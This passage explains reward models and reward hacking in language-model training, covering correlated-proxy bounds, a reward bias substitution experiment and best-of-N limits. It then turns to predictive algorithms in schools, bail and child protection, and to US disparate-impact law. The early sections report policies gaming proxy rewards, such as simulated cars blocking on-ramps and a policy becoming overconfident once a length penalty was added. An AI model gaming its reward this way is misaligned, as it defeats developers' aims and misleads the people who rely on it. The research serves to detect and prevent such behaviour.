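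Reducing a reward model's average error on ordinary samples does not necessarily improve the policy optimized against it. If the terrible answer occurred once in a million answers instead of once in a thousand, the average error would be a thousand times smaller, but a policy that maximized the score without restraint would still give that answer every time.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as the language model before reinforcement learning or ordinary human drivers. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under the base policy, so the correlation may not hold once training changes the policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, the average speed of all cars is a reasonable proxy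 for short journeys as long as people drive normally. Self-driving cars trained to raise it learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the motorway but kept the cars on the ramps from ever arriving.

This definition excludes a reward that was never any good, and it doesn't count a merely disappointing result as hacking. It also leads to a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and measure each gain in standard deviations under that policy. Then

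true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

The χ² divergence averages the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one, then subtracts one, whereas the KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio. For best-of-N sampling, the χ² divergence is N²/(2N − 1) − 1, or about N/2 when N is large.

If the scores for a prompt follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.8 guarantees some improvement up to about 20 samples, and a correlation of 0.95 guarantees it up to about 140. Improvement can continue past these limits. In the terrible-answer example, if terrible answers score 5 standard deviations above average, the correlation is about 0.95 and selection beats a random answer until roughly 470 samples.

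Laidlaw and colleagues therefore suggest penalizing the χ² divergence during training instead of the KL divergence. When the terrible answer goes from 0.1% of outputs to 63%, it becomes 632 times more probable. The χ² divergence uses this ratio directly, while the KL divergence uses only its logarithm, about 6.4.

For systems that act over many steps, the paper compares how often each policy reaches each situation as well as how it acts there. In a simulation of diabetes care, giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the policy's actions, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. The table shows true reward in each environment's own units, where higher is better.

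| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Blood sugar control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, every policy did worse than the one it started from. The new penalty helped most with blood sugar, where the usual one gave no improvement. For the chatbot, which answers a single prompt, only the change from KL to χ² applies. The advantage there is 0.13, which is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. Of the several penalty strengths tried, the table reports the one with the highest true reward, which a developer couldn't see outside a simulation.

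### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Slow improvement is another problem, separate from reward hacking. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model may improve a policy extremely slowly.

Ranking accuracy doesn't measure how far apart scores are, but policy-gradient methods such as PPO depend on those distances. They make an answer more probable according to how far its score exceeds the policy's current average. Suppose every answer the policy is likely to write scores between 0.50 and 0.51. Even if the reward model ranks these answers perfectly, their scores are so close to the average that training hardly changes the policy. Rescaling the scores to a standard range doesn't necessarily help, because scores for answers the policy almost never writes may take up most of that range.

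Razin and colleagues show that a policy improves slowly when the reward model gives similar scores to the policy's own answers. The minimum time for any fixed improvement scales as the variance of those scores to the power −1/3, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum is ten times longer.

To test this, the researchers treated one reward model's scores as the true reward and used several other reward models to train a small language model. One of these ranked every pair correctly, but the researchers had compressed its scores, giving a variance of 0.11. Another was right on only 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers and had a variance of 0.63. True reward rose significantly more slowly with the perfect ranker than with less accurate models. After one pass through the prompts, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's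 own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. The experiment used only a handful of reward models, including one built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation may not be typical.

Accuracy mattered more as training continued. With less accurate reward models, true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate ones also tended to reach a given true reward with less change. In best-of-N sampling, where only the order of the scores matters, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

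The variance also depends on the policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with the same four public reward models, the best reward model was not the same for every language model.

### Errors that help, hurt or hardly matter

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* examines which of a reward model's errors affect policy-gradient training. In the simplest case it considers, each output has its own logit, a number that determines its probability. Training changes the logit at the rate

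probability × (score − average score).

During training, an output gains at a rate equal to its probability times its score above average, so an improbable output gains very slowly even if its score is high. An output with probability 0.001 that scores 1 point above average gains at a rate of 0.001. An output with probability 0.3 that scores only 0.2 points above average gains at 0.06, 60 times as fast. One terrible answer in a thousand that the reward model scores highly may therefore do little harm in training, although it ruins best-of-1,000 selection. In best-of-N sampling, an answer's probability affects only whether it appears among the samples, and the sample with the highest score is then selected.

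One might think rare outputs have little influence simply because training seldom samples them. But the result holds even for an idealized method that takes every possible output into account at every step. If the proxy and the true reward differ only on certain outputs, policies trained on each of them stay within ε of each other until time T, provided that those outputs' combined starting probability is at most

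2ε / (Δe^(10B²T)).

ε limits how far the two policies can differ in the probability they give to any set of outputs. Δ is the largest error in the reward, and B is the largest size of the numerical features that describe an output. The permitted probability of an error shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so the guarantee soon becomes useless for an error as common as one in a thousand.

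A case with two outputs shows what can happen after that. The ordinary output scores 0, the terrible one scores 1, and the policy starts out producing the terrible one 0.1% of the time. Under the rule above, that share reaches 0.2% after about 250 units of training time, 1% after about 450, and 50% by about 506. A developer who checked the policy halfway through would see almost no sign of trouble.

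| Error in the reward | Effect on policy-gradient training |
|---|---|
| A bad output gets the top score | Harmful, because the policy may learn to produce it |
| A bad but common output gets a middling score | Harmful, because the policy may get stuck on it |
| An output gets a wrong score that is below the policy's average | Usually benign |
| A very improbable output gets a wrong score | Benign for a limited time |
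| A mediocre but common output gets a low score | Can be beneficial |

An error in the reward model can help when it keeps a mediocre output from crowding out the best one. Suppose the best output scores 1 but is rare, a mediocre one scores 0.8 and is much more common, and everything else scores −1. The mediocre output gains probability so quickly that the best one becomes even rarer. Soon nearly every output is the mediocre one, the average score is close to 0.8, and training almost stops. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, the policy moves straight to the best one.

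When developers give partial credit, a model can learn only part of what they want. In one experiment, a small language model had to meet two requirements in each answer, such as starting with a verb. When each requirement earned half a point and one was much easier than the other, the model sometimes learned only the easier one. Giving credit only for meeting both could lead it to learn both. When the two were about equally easy at the start, the model usually learned both under either scheme.

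The researchers also trained four language models with 13 reward models each and gave improbable answers less weight when calculating accuracy. This did not consistently make accuracy a better guide to which reward model would work best. Errors on improbable answers therefore don't seem to be the main reason that accuracy predicted training results poorly in these experiments.

### Removing a bias or moving it elsewhere

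When a developer notices a policy exploiting a particular error in the reward model, the natural response is to correct the reward model. For example, policies often learn to write long answers because reward models tend to favour length. Lamparth and colleagues tested the effect of penalizing length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with a widely used type of reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens (word fragments) in an answer. They repeated each training run four times.

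| Measure | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but the policy also became more confident and answered fewer trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice test would have concluded that the penalty worked. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

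Lamparth and colleagues call it reward bias substitution when a policy that can no longer raise its score by writing more raises it in another way that the reward model wrongly favours. A length penalty discourages hedging both because hedges add words and because reward models tend to score hedged answers lower, so dropping hedges is another way to raise the score. This explanation fits the results, but the policy may have lost some accuracy simply because writing less led it to reason less before answering. The experiment covers only one small policy and one reward model.

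Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers could not have ruled out this result. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit distribution can always distinguish a bias that the developer removed from one that moved elsewhere, even if the developer knows the true reward of every answer in the audit.

The proof uses answers with three traits, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality. The reward model adds up all three, and the developer corrects it by removing length. The three traits are unrelated among the audited answers, but they may be correlated in answers from the policy that the developer is about to train.

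With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each output's original probability by e^(score/β) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In this example, that shifts the average of each trait by its covariance with the score, divided by β. Removing length from the score therefore lowers average confidence and average quality by each trait's covariance with length, divided by β. If the covariance is negative, the average rises. The table shows four starting policies with β = 1 and every trait's variance equal to 1.

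| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but bias moved |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Bias moved, worse answers |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audited answers and the two reward models are identical in all four rows, so any score calculated from them is identical too. (In the published proof, the correlation of −0.5 with confidence is +0.5, so confidence falls. The paper counts a change in either direction as a move, and the proof works equally well with either sign.)

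The proof depends on the audited answers coming from somewhere other than the starting policy. If they come from that policy and the developer knows β, the developer can weight each answer by e^(score/β) to estimate what training would do. This works badly if the trained policy is far from the starting one, because a few answers then carry nearly all the weight. The theorem also shows only that an audit can fail, without estimating how often this happens.

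Lamparth and colleagues also prove what evidence would be enough to show that a correction worked. The developer has to train one policy with the original reward model and another with the corrected one, then compare their answers. The correction worked if true reward has risen and no other unwanted trait has changed on average. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the comparison with at least two different starting policies. A short training run or best-of-N sampling is enough. Someone still has to judge the true quality of the answers, and the comparison can't detect a shift to a trait that nobody measured.

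None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed shows that optimizing a policy against a reward model improved it in every setting without making other unwanted traits worse. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the drop appeared in the survey's own retests. Another 12 found that the trained policy improved but didn't report what happened to other unwanted traits. The remaining 13 didn't measure whether true reward had changed.

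One of the retests shows that a correction can succeed on its own metric and still introduce a new bias. A published method for removing length bias reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 across five reward models. That figure pools answers to different prompts, but a policy has to choose between answers to the same prompt. Among those, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them this new bias was larger than the old one. On a set of mathematics problems, one reward model's best-of-N accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points.

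### When optimization is mild enough

Optimization can make the answers that a reward model misjudges more common, and how far we can rely on held-out accuracy depends mainly on how large that increase can be. Best-of-N sampling can make any kind of answer at most N times as common. If terrible answers make up 0.1% of a policy's output, they will make up at most 1.6% of the answers chosen from 16 samples. High accuracy on the policy's own answers is therefore strong evidence that selection will help, unless even a few terrible answers would be unacceptable.

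With 100 samples, the developer would need fewer than one in 10,000 random answers to be terrible to be sure of keeping terrible answers below 1% of those the reward model chooses. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 random answers with no terrible ones. Checking the chosen answers directly takes much less work. If people examine 300 of them and find no terrible ones, the developer can be equally confident that the rate among chosen answers is below 1%.

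Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and a small KL divergence offers less protection than it may seem to. A policy can go from giving the terrible answer 0.1% of the time to giving it 10% of the time with a KL divergence of only 0.37. Best-of-100 sampling produces nearly the same share of terrible answers, but its KL divergence is 3.6 because it also changes the policy in many other ways. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare different optimization methods.

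The strength of the KL penalty matters a great deal if training runs to completion. Suppose the terrible answer scores 1 point more than all the others, which score equally. By the formula for the best policy, it makes up 0.7% of outputs when β is 0.5, 13% when β is 0.2, and 96% when β is 0.1. Stopping training early also helps. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty improved gold reward no more than stopping early would have, though they thought this might depend on their training settings.

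Regularly retraining the reward model, as Anthropic did in its early system, allows more optimization. If a laboratory covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, each with a new reward model, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of βd ln k, where β is again the constant that governs losses. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first.

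## Whether an accurate forecast supports the decision based on it

A forecast can be accurate about a good target and still lead to a bad decision. The internet provider correctly predicted which new hires would struggle, but they struggled because of long commutes, which a mentor couldn't shorten. Premise 4 is that acting on a prediction advances the goal, and the evidence needed to support it depends on the decision.

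### Umbrellas and rain dances

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two decisions about rain. Someone facing a drought who must decide whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Someone who sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella to work needs to know only how likely rain is, because the umbrella has no effect on the weather.

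Let X be the action, Y the outcome, and π the payoff, which depends on both. A small change in the action changes the payoff by

dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X).

Here ∂π/∂X is the value of the action at a given outcome. An umbrella is worth a lot in heavy rain and nothing in sunshine, so its owner has to predict Y. For the rain dance, ∂π/∂X is zero, because the dance is worth nothing apart from any rain it brings. The term ∂Y/∂X is the effect of the action on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal evidence. It is zero for the umbrella, because carrying one doesn't affect the rain.

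The paper's main example is hip and knee replacement for elderly Americans. The operation costs about $15,000 and recovery takes months, so a patient who dies within the year gets little from it. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on the insurance claims of 65,395 patients and tested it on another 32,695. Overall, 4.2% of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, but among the tenth with the highest predicted risk, 24% did. They simulated reallocating the operations from that tenth to eligible people of median risk who had not had surgery. Across Medicare, the public insurance programme for the elderly, this would avert 10,512 futile operations a year and free $158 million for patients who would benefit. It would also postpone surgery for about 38,500 people who would have survived the year, between three and four for every futile operation averted.

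Even this decision needs more than a forecast. Predicted survival indicates how long a patient would have the new joint, but not how much pain it would relieve. If the patients most likely to die were also in the worst pain, the swap could do more harm than good. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this and found that physical therapy, joint injections and doctor visits for joint pain did not vary significantly with predicted risk. They also excluded deaths in the first month, which the surgery itself might have caused. A more accurate forecast of death could not have replaced either step, because both concern the effects of surgery.

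Wang and colleagues doubt that many real problems resemble the umbrella example. In their analysis, they found no problem in which a decision-maker could identify the best action without a causal model.

### What a forecast leaves out

Records show how people fared under the treatment they received, but a decision-maker often needs to know how they would fare under a different one. Wang and colleagues mention a model of hospital readmission that rated patients with asthma as low risk. These patients did return less often, because hospitals tended to put them in intensive care, where they got better treatment. If a hospital used the low scores to justify sending them to an ordinary ward, they would lose the treatment that had made their scores low.

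The joint-replacement simulation may have a milder version of this problem. Its model learned from patients whom surgeons had agreed to operate on. Surgeons may have turned other patients away for signs of frailty that insurance claims don't record. If so, the substitutes would die sooner than the model predicts, and the swap would prevent fewer futile operations.

A decision can also have consequences that the target omits. Ludwig and Mullainathan call the resulting error omitted payoff bias. Suppose a company hires the applicants it correctly predicts will sell the most. If some of them are rude to customers and colleagues, the company's total sales may still fall in the long run. Similarly, a forecast of crime doesn't include the harm to a defendant who loses a job while detained before trial.

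Finally, acting on a prediction can change the outcome. Charging a risky borrower more interest makes the loan harder to repay, which makes the predicted default more likely. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that higher bail can also make reoffending more likely. Sometimes changing the outcome is the purpose, as when a school predicts which pupils will drop out so that it can help them stay.

### A model that stays accurate while patients die

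*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a harmful model's accuracy may improve, so the harm may not show up as a drop in accuracy.

Their example is a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer, because the side effects are hard on them. The hospital decides to reserve it for patients who will probably live at least six months, and builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer get the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients who benefited most from it.

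Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive at least six months. Without it, 60 of the slow group would still survive that long, but only 20 of the fast group would. Under the new rule, 20 more patients therefore die within six months, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are further apart.

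The opposite can happen when a hospital treats its highest-risk patients. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack without treatment, and a drug reduces the number in the high-risk group to 15.

| Use of the model | AUC before | AUC after | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours | 0.60 | 0.71 | 20 more deaths within six months |
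| Give the drug to patients at high risk of a heart attack | 0.70 | 0.56 | 25 fewer heart attacks |

An auditor who looked only at AUC would keep the harmful model and withdraw the useful one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show how to interpret a change in AUC if the auditor knows whether the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and whether it now treats the patients with good prospects or those with bad ones. Their results assume that the model sorts patients into two groups, so real cases will often be harder to interpret.

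The radiotherapy model would have failed a calibration check after deployment, since it predicted 40% survival for the fast group and only 20% survived. But a useful model would fail the same check. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, the hospital has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. Retraining can also hide the harm, because a model retrained on the new records would predict 20% survival for the fast group and be well calibrated again, while the hospital went on withholding the treatment.

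They recommend a trial that gives randomly chosen doctors access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. The American and European regulatory guidance they reviewed focused on monitoring predictive performance, which would miss the harm in the radiotherapy example.

### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues object to a whole class of systems they call "predictive optimization", in which machine learning predicts a future outcome for an individual and someone uses the prediction to make a decision about that individual. A college uses such a system if it predicts each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the highest predictions. The class doesn't include admitting everyone above a fixed test mark, or training a model to imitate the college's admissions officers.

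The researchers looked through 387 news reports, papers, web pages and descriptions of modelling contests, and found 47 possible examples. From these they chose the eight consequential systems introduced earlier, including COMPAS and the Allegheny tool, and checked each against seven objections.

| Objection | Example |
|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | A pupil may be likely to leave school because the family is moving, so extra teaching won't help |
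| The target differs from the goal | Arrests stand in for crimes |
| The training data differ from the cases the system meets | In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial score, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so courts detain too many people |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A formula with two inputs does nearly as well as COMPAS, which has 137 |
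| Errors fall unequally on different groups | If two groups reoffend at different rates, a calibrated score can't have the same false-positive rate for both |
| People cannot effectively contest decisions | Defendants cannot correct mistakes in the criminal history that COMPAS uses |
| People change their behaviour to suit the score | A plan to give kidneys to those who would live longest with them would have weakened patients' incentive to look after their own |

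The objection about contesting decisions weakens one of the developers' selling points, that their systems save staff time. To challenge a decision, a person needs an explanation of it, access to the data behind it, and someone with the time and authority to review the case, all of which cost money. None of the eight systems seemed to offer an adequate way to challenge a decision. The worst failure Wang and colleagues describe was in the Netherlands, where they say officials using an algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud. Many of the decisions relied on incorrect data that the parents could not correct, and the scandal led the prime minister and his cabinet to resign.

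Access to the data would not solve the whole problem. A parent accused of fraud can produce a receipt as evidence, but a defendant detained because of a forecast can't prove that she would have come back to court.

Because the objections recur, Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimization is presumptively illegitimate. At a minimum, they say, a system must deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promise. Critics have so far had to show that each system does harm, but Wang and colleagues want developers to show that it doesn't, by answering 27 questions before anyone uses it. They would demand more of a system if a government runs it, people can't go elsewhere, the stakes are high, or it imposes a burden such as detention. They have little objection to a travel agency predicting who is about to book a holiday. The abstract of their 2024 version replaces "presumptively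 illegitimate" with the claim that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms".

In the 2023 draft, the evidence is partial or circumstantial for more than half of the 56 combinations of system and objection, including all seven for Velogica, which scores applicants for life insurance. Wang and colleagues reply that direct evidence is hard to get when developers disclose little. That is a good reason to put the burden of proof on developers, but a weaker reason to conclude that their systems have failed. The researchers also narrowed their search to severe and widespread uses, so the eight systems they selected may not represent other systems.

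### What the defenders reply

Most of the seven objections also apply to people. A judge deciding bail is also making a prediction. She sees what happens only to the defendants she releases, learns about crime mainly from arrests, and may be unable to explain her hunches. Wang and colleagues grant that human judgment is noisy, costly and biased, so abandoning a model may not remove the flaws.

The best evidence for this reply is the bail study *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), which uses the comparison with lenient and strict judges described earlier. In the simulation, a court that followed the algorithm could reduce crime by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or jail up to 42% fewer people without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the court could get these gains while reducing the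 share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. Results were similar in national data.

They also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. The results suggested that a key problem was that judges treated irrelevant details as informative.

The bail study deals with selective outcomes better than most, but it only simulates a court that follows the algorithm. In practice, a judge sees the score and may ignore it. Liu and colleagues cite a warning that, for this reason, building a social preference into a prediction can backfire if whoever makes the final decision doesn't share it. Kleinberg and colleagues themselves say that the value of machine learning depends on a clear link between predictions and decisions.

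Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, extend the defence to regulation, medicine and education as well as criminal justice. They divide each algorithm's benefit to the public by its net cost to the government. In all four areas the result was infinite, which means the benefits were positive and the government would recover its costs. They conclude that algorithms deserve much more research and careful evaluation, not that governments should expand these programmes.

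Wang and colleagues agree that alternatives matter and accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harms. As alternatives, they suggest simple rules based on categories, or a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Both sides therefore need to know what happens when an institution adopts a score, and a few studies have measured this directly.

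### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a score for every pupil in the middle grades, estimating the pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared these scores with the outcomes of about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and under 70% of the high-risk group. The AUC was 0.80, so the scores ranked pupils well.

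The ranking was less fair than one would expect from the AUC. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, White pupils scored about 0.35 and others about 0.6. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would have helped White pupils before equally vulnerable classmates.

To find out whether the warnings helped, the researchers used the department's cut-off. A pupil got the high-risk label if their score plus a margin of about 0.03 was below 0.785. Pupils just below and just above the cut-off were nearly alike, but the department advised schools to attend to labeled pupils first. If the label leads to useful help, graduation rates should be higher just below the cut-off than just above it.

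Graduation rates were 4.8 percentage points higher, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.0 to 11.6, so the data are also compatible with no benefit. A 4.8-point gain would be large, about the difference between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles for graduation. Because the method compares pupils near the cut-off, it provides little evidence about those at the greatest risk, or about how pupils would have done if the state had never introduced the scores.

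One possible explanation is that schools didn't know what to do with a warning. Liu and colleagues report that the department gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and didn't systematically record what schools did. So nobody can tell whether schools tried things that didn't work or did very little. Trials elsewhere have also been disappointing. In one that Perdomo and colleagues describe, the federal government randomly assigned about half of 73 schools to adopt an early warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence, but no detectable change in suspensions or low grades.

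Perdomo and colleagues also question whether the state needed a score for each pupil. Wisconsin's school districts are so segregated by income and race that, within a school, a pupil's test scores and other recorded characteristics are only weakly related to graduation. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. A model that uses only information about schools and districts is slightly less accurate than one that also uses individual data. But they show that if help works equally well for any pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate, choosing pupils by school and district would do at least as much good as choosing them by individual score.

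The argument depends on that assumption about who benefits, because a programme that helps only pupils with a particular difficulty would have to identify those pupils. The researchers also warn against applying the result to places as different from Wisconsin as New York City. Within those limits, individual data made the forecasts more accurate, but the added accuracy had no demonstrated value.

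### Showing a judge the score

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the step that the bail simulation had to assume. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes it as the first randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment, which is meant to help judges decide whom to release before trial. The judge received the assessment's recommendation in a randomly chosen set of cases. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) gives more background.

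Most research on bail is limited because nobody can observe how defendants who had to post cash bail would have behaved without it. The trial avoids this problem through random assignment. Suppose the judge saw the recommendation in 1,000 cases and not in another 1,000, and that 610 people in the first group went free without bail and stayed out of trouble, compared with 600 in the second. Because the cases were assigned at random, each group should contain about the same number of people who would have stayed out of trouble if released without bail. The judge therefore imposed needless bail on about ten fewer people in the group with the recommendation.

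In the real trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) found that the recommendations did not improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions on cash bail. Replacing the judge with the assessment, or with a large language model, would have made the decisions less accurate. An earlier analysis of preliminary data suggested that the recommendations might be too severe unless one considers a new crime very bad. How bad a new crime is compared with an unnecessary detention is a question about payoffs, which a more accurate forecast can't answer.

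This result and the bail study's could both be correct, though they seem to conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues built a machine-learning model for the decision they studied and compared it with many judges. The Dane County trial tested a standard assessment with one judge, who may have been better than most. The trial is stronger evidence about what happens when a court adopts this assessment, but weaker evidence about what a better algorithm could achieve. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer randomized trial of the same assessment in Utah, in which the researchers could also see all the information the judges had. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the wider literature and finds that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

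### Child-protection workers who did not follow the score

The most encouraging trial took place in a large Colorado county, where small teams of social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. They investigate about 30% of reports. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomly varied whether a team could see an algorithm's score for a reported family, across 4,681 children over 17 months. The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted placement in foster care within two years. It summarised the family's past contact with the agency and did not use the new allegation, which the workers had just heard read aloud.

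Grimon and Mills judged the results by hospital records, which neither the algorithm's developers nor the workers had used. When teams could see the score, children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though this result is somewhat uncertain (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The number of children in the worst 1% on this index fell by 60%, but the researchers had not registered that comparison in advance. One of the tool's developers also helps lead the research programme that the study belongs to.

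The AUC was 0.76, slightly lower than the AUC of the Wisconsin scores, whose benefit remains uncertain. The two figures come from different tasks, and comparing them is a poor way to tell which system helped.

Surprisingly, the workers did not investigate more children with high scores. The total number of investigations also stayed the same, but they chose different children. When the score was available, later harm was lower among the children they did not investigate, so they were missing fewer endangered children. Among those they did investigate, the share with an injury that the agency discovered rose from 6% to about 11%.

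Grimon and Mills think the score saved the workers from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what was new in the report. Notes from the meetings support this, since teams with the score more often mentioned who had custody, other children in the home, and whether a problem was recent. Nearly all the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those in which the notes expressed uncertainty. The workers may also have considered whom an investigation would help, which the score did not predict. Many children with the highest scores already had an open case or a recent investigation, so another visit might have added little.

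The trial also addresses the concern that scores trained on past decisions will reproduce their bias. Without the score, Black children with below-median risk were 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children with similar scores, but with it, the rates were about the same. Only 170 children in the sample were Black, so the size of this change is very uncertain. Differences in harm between groups also appeared to narrow, but the change was not statistically significant.

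The algorithm did not decide alone for any group of families, because state law requires some investigations whatever the score. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that no child would have come to more harm if the algorithm had cancelled an investigation the workers chose to make. Even so, across all realistic estimates of how much an investigation helps, children came to slightly less harm when workers used the score than they would have under the algorithm alone, though the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The algorithm alone would also have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than workers without the score did.

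A milder rule, requiring an investigation whenever a child scores 20, would have gained the agency little, because workers who could see the score had already found most of the children the rule was meant to catch. Children with that score whom these workers did not investigate went on to suffer harm only about 0.1 standard deviations above the average. The figure was almost 0.6 in the control group, which seems to support the rule, but workers there could not see the score.

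## Business necessity in discrimination law

The internet provider's model could satisfy the first four premises and still reject far more applicants from one ethnic group than from another. Premise 5 is that such harm is justified given the available alternatives. American courts have been deciding when such harm is justified since 1971. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer can violate it unintentionally by using a neutral practice that has a disparate impact, unless the practice is a business necessity.

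Lawyers now disagree about how much evidence that defence requires. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argued that employers should need very little. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, wrote it in response to a question from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII.

### An employer that had not checked

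At its Dan River power station in North Carolina, Duke Power used to employ Black workers only in the labour department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in the all-white departments. On the day Title VII took effect in 1965, the company added two written aptitude tests to the high school diploma it already required for better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men.

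In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the Black workers who had sued. The justices didn't dispute the lower courts' finding of no intent to discriminate, but they objected that nobody had shown the company's diploma requirement or its intelligence tests to be "significantly related to successful job performance". The company had never studied the question, and white employees it had hired earlier without diplomas were still doing their jobs well.

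Under Griggs, an employer needs evidence that any requirement with a disparate impact is related to the job. Some employers still lack such evidence. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, describes a settlement with a trucking company. The company had rejected women solely because of a test, with no evidence that the test was related to the job, although many of the women had already driven trucks successfully. Griggs did not settle how accurate a prediction has to be, or what it has to predict.

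### Three steps and a burden of proof

Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A case that reaches trial goes through three steps.

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with a smaller disparate impact.

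Congress passed the 1991 Act in response to *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), in which the Supreme Court ruled that an employer need only produce some evidence of a business reason, and that the workers must then persuade the court to reject it. The Act instead requires the employer to persuade the court, so the employer loses at step 2 if the evidence for and against a hiring test is evenly balanced. The Act doesn't define "job related" or "business necessity".

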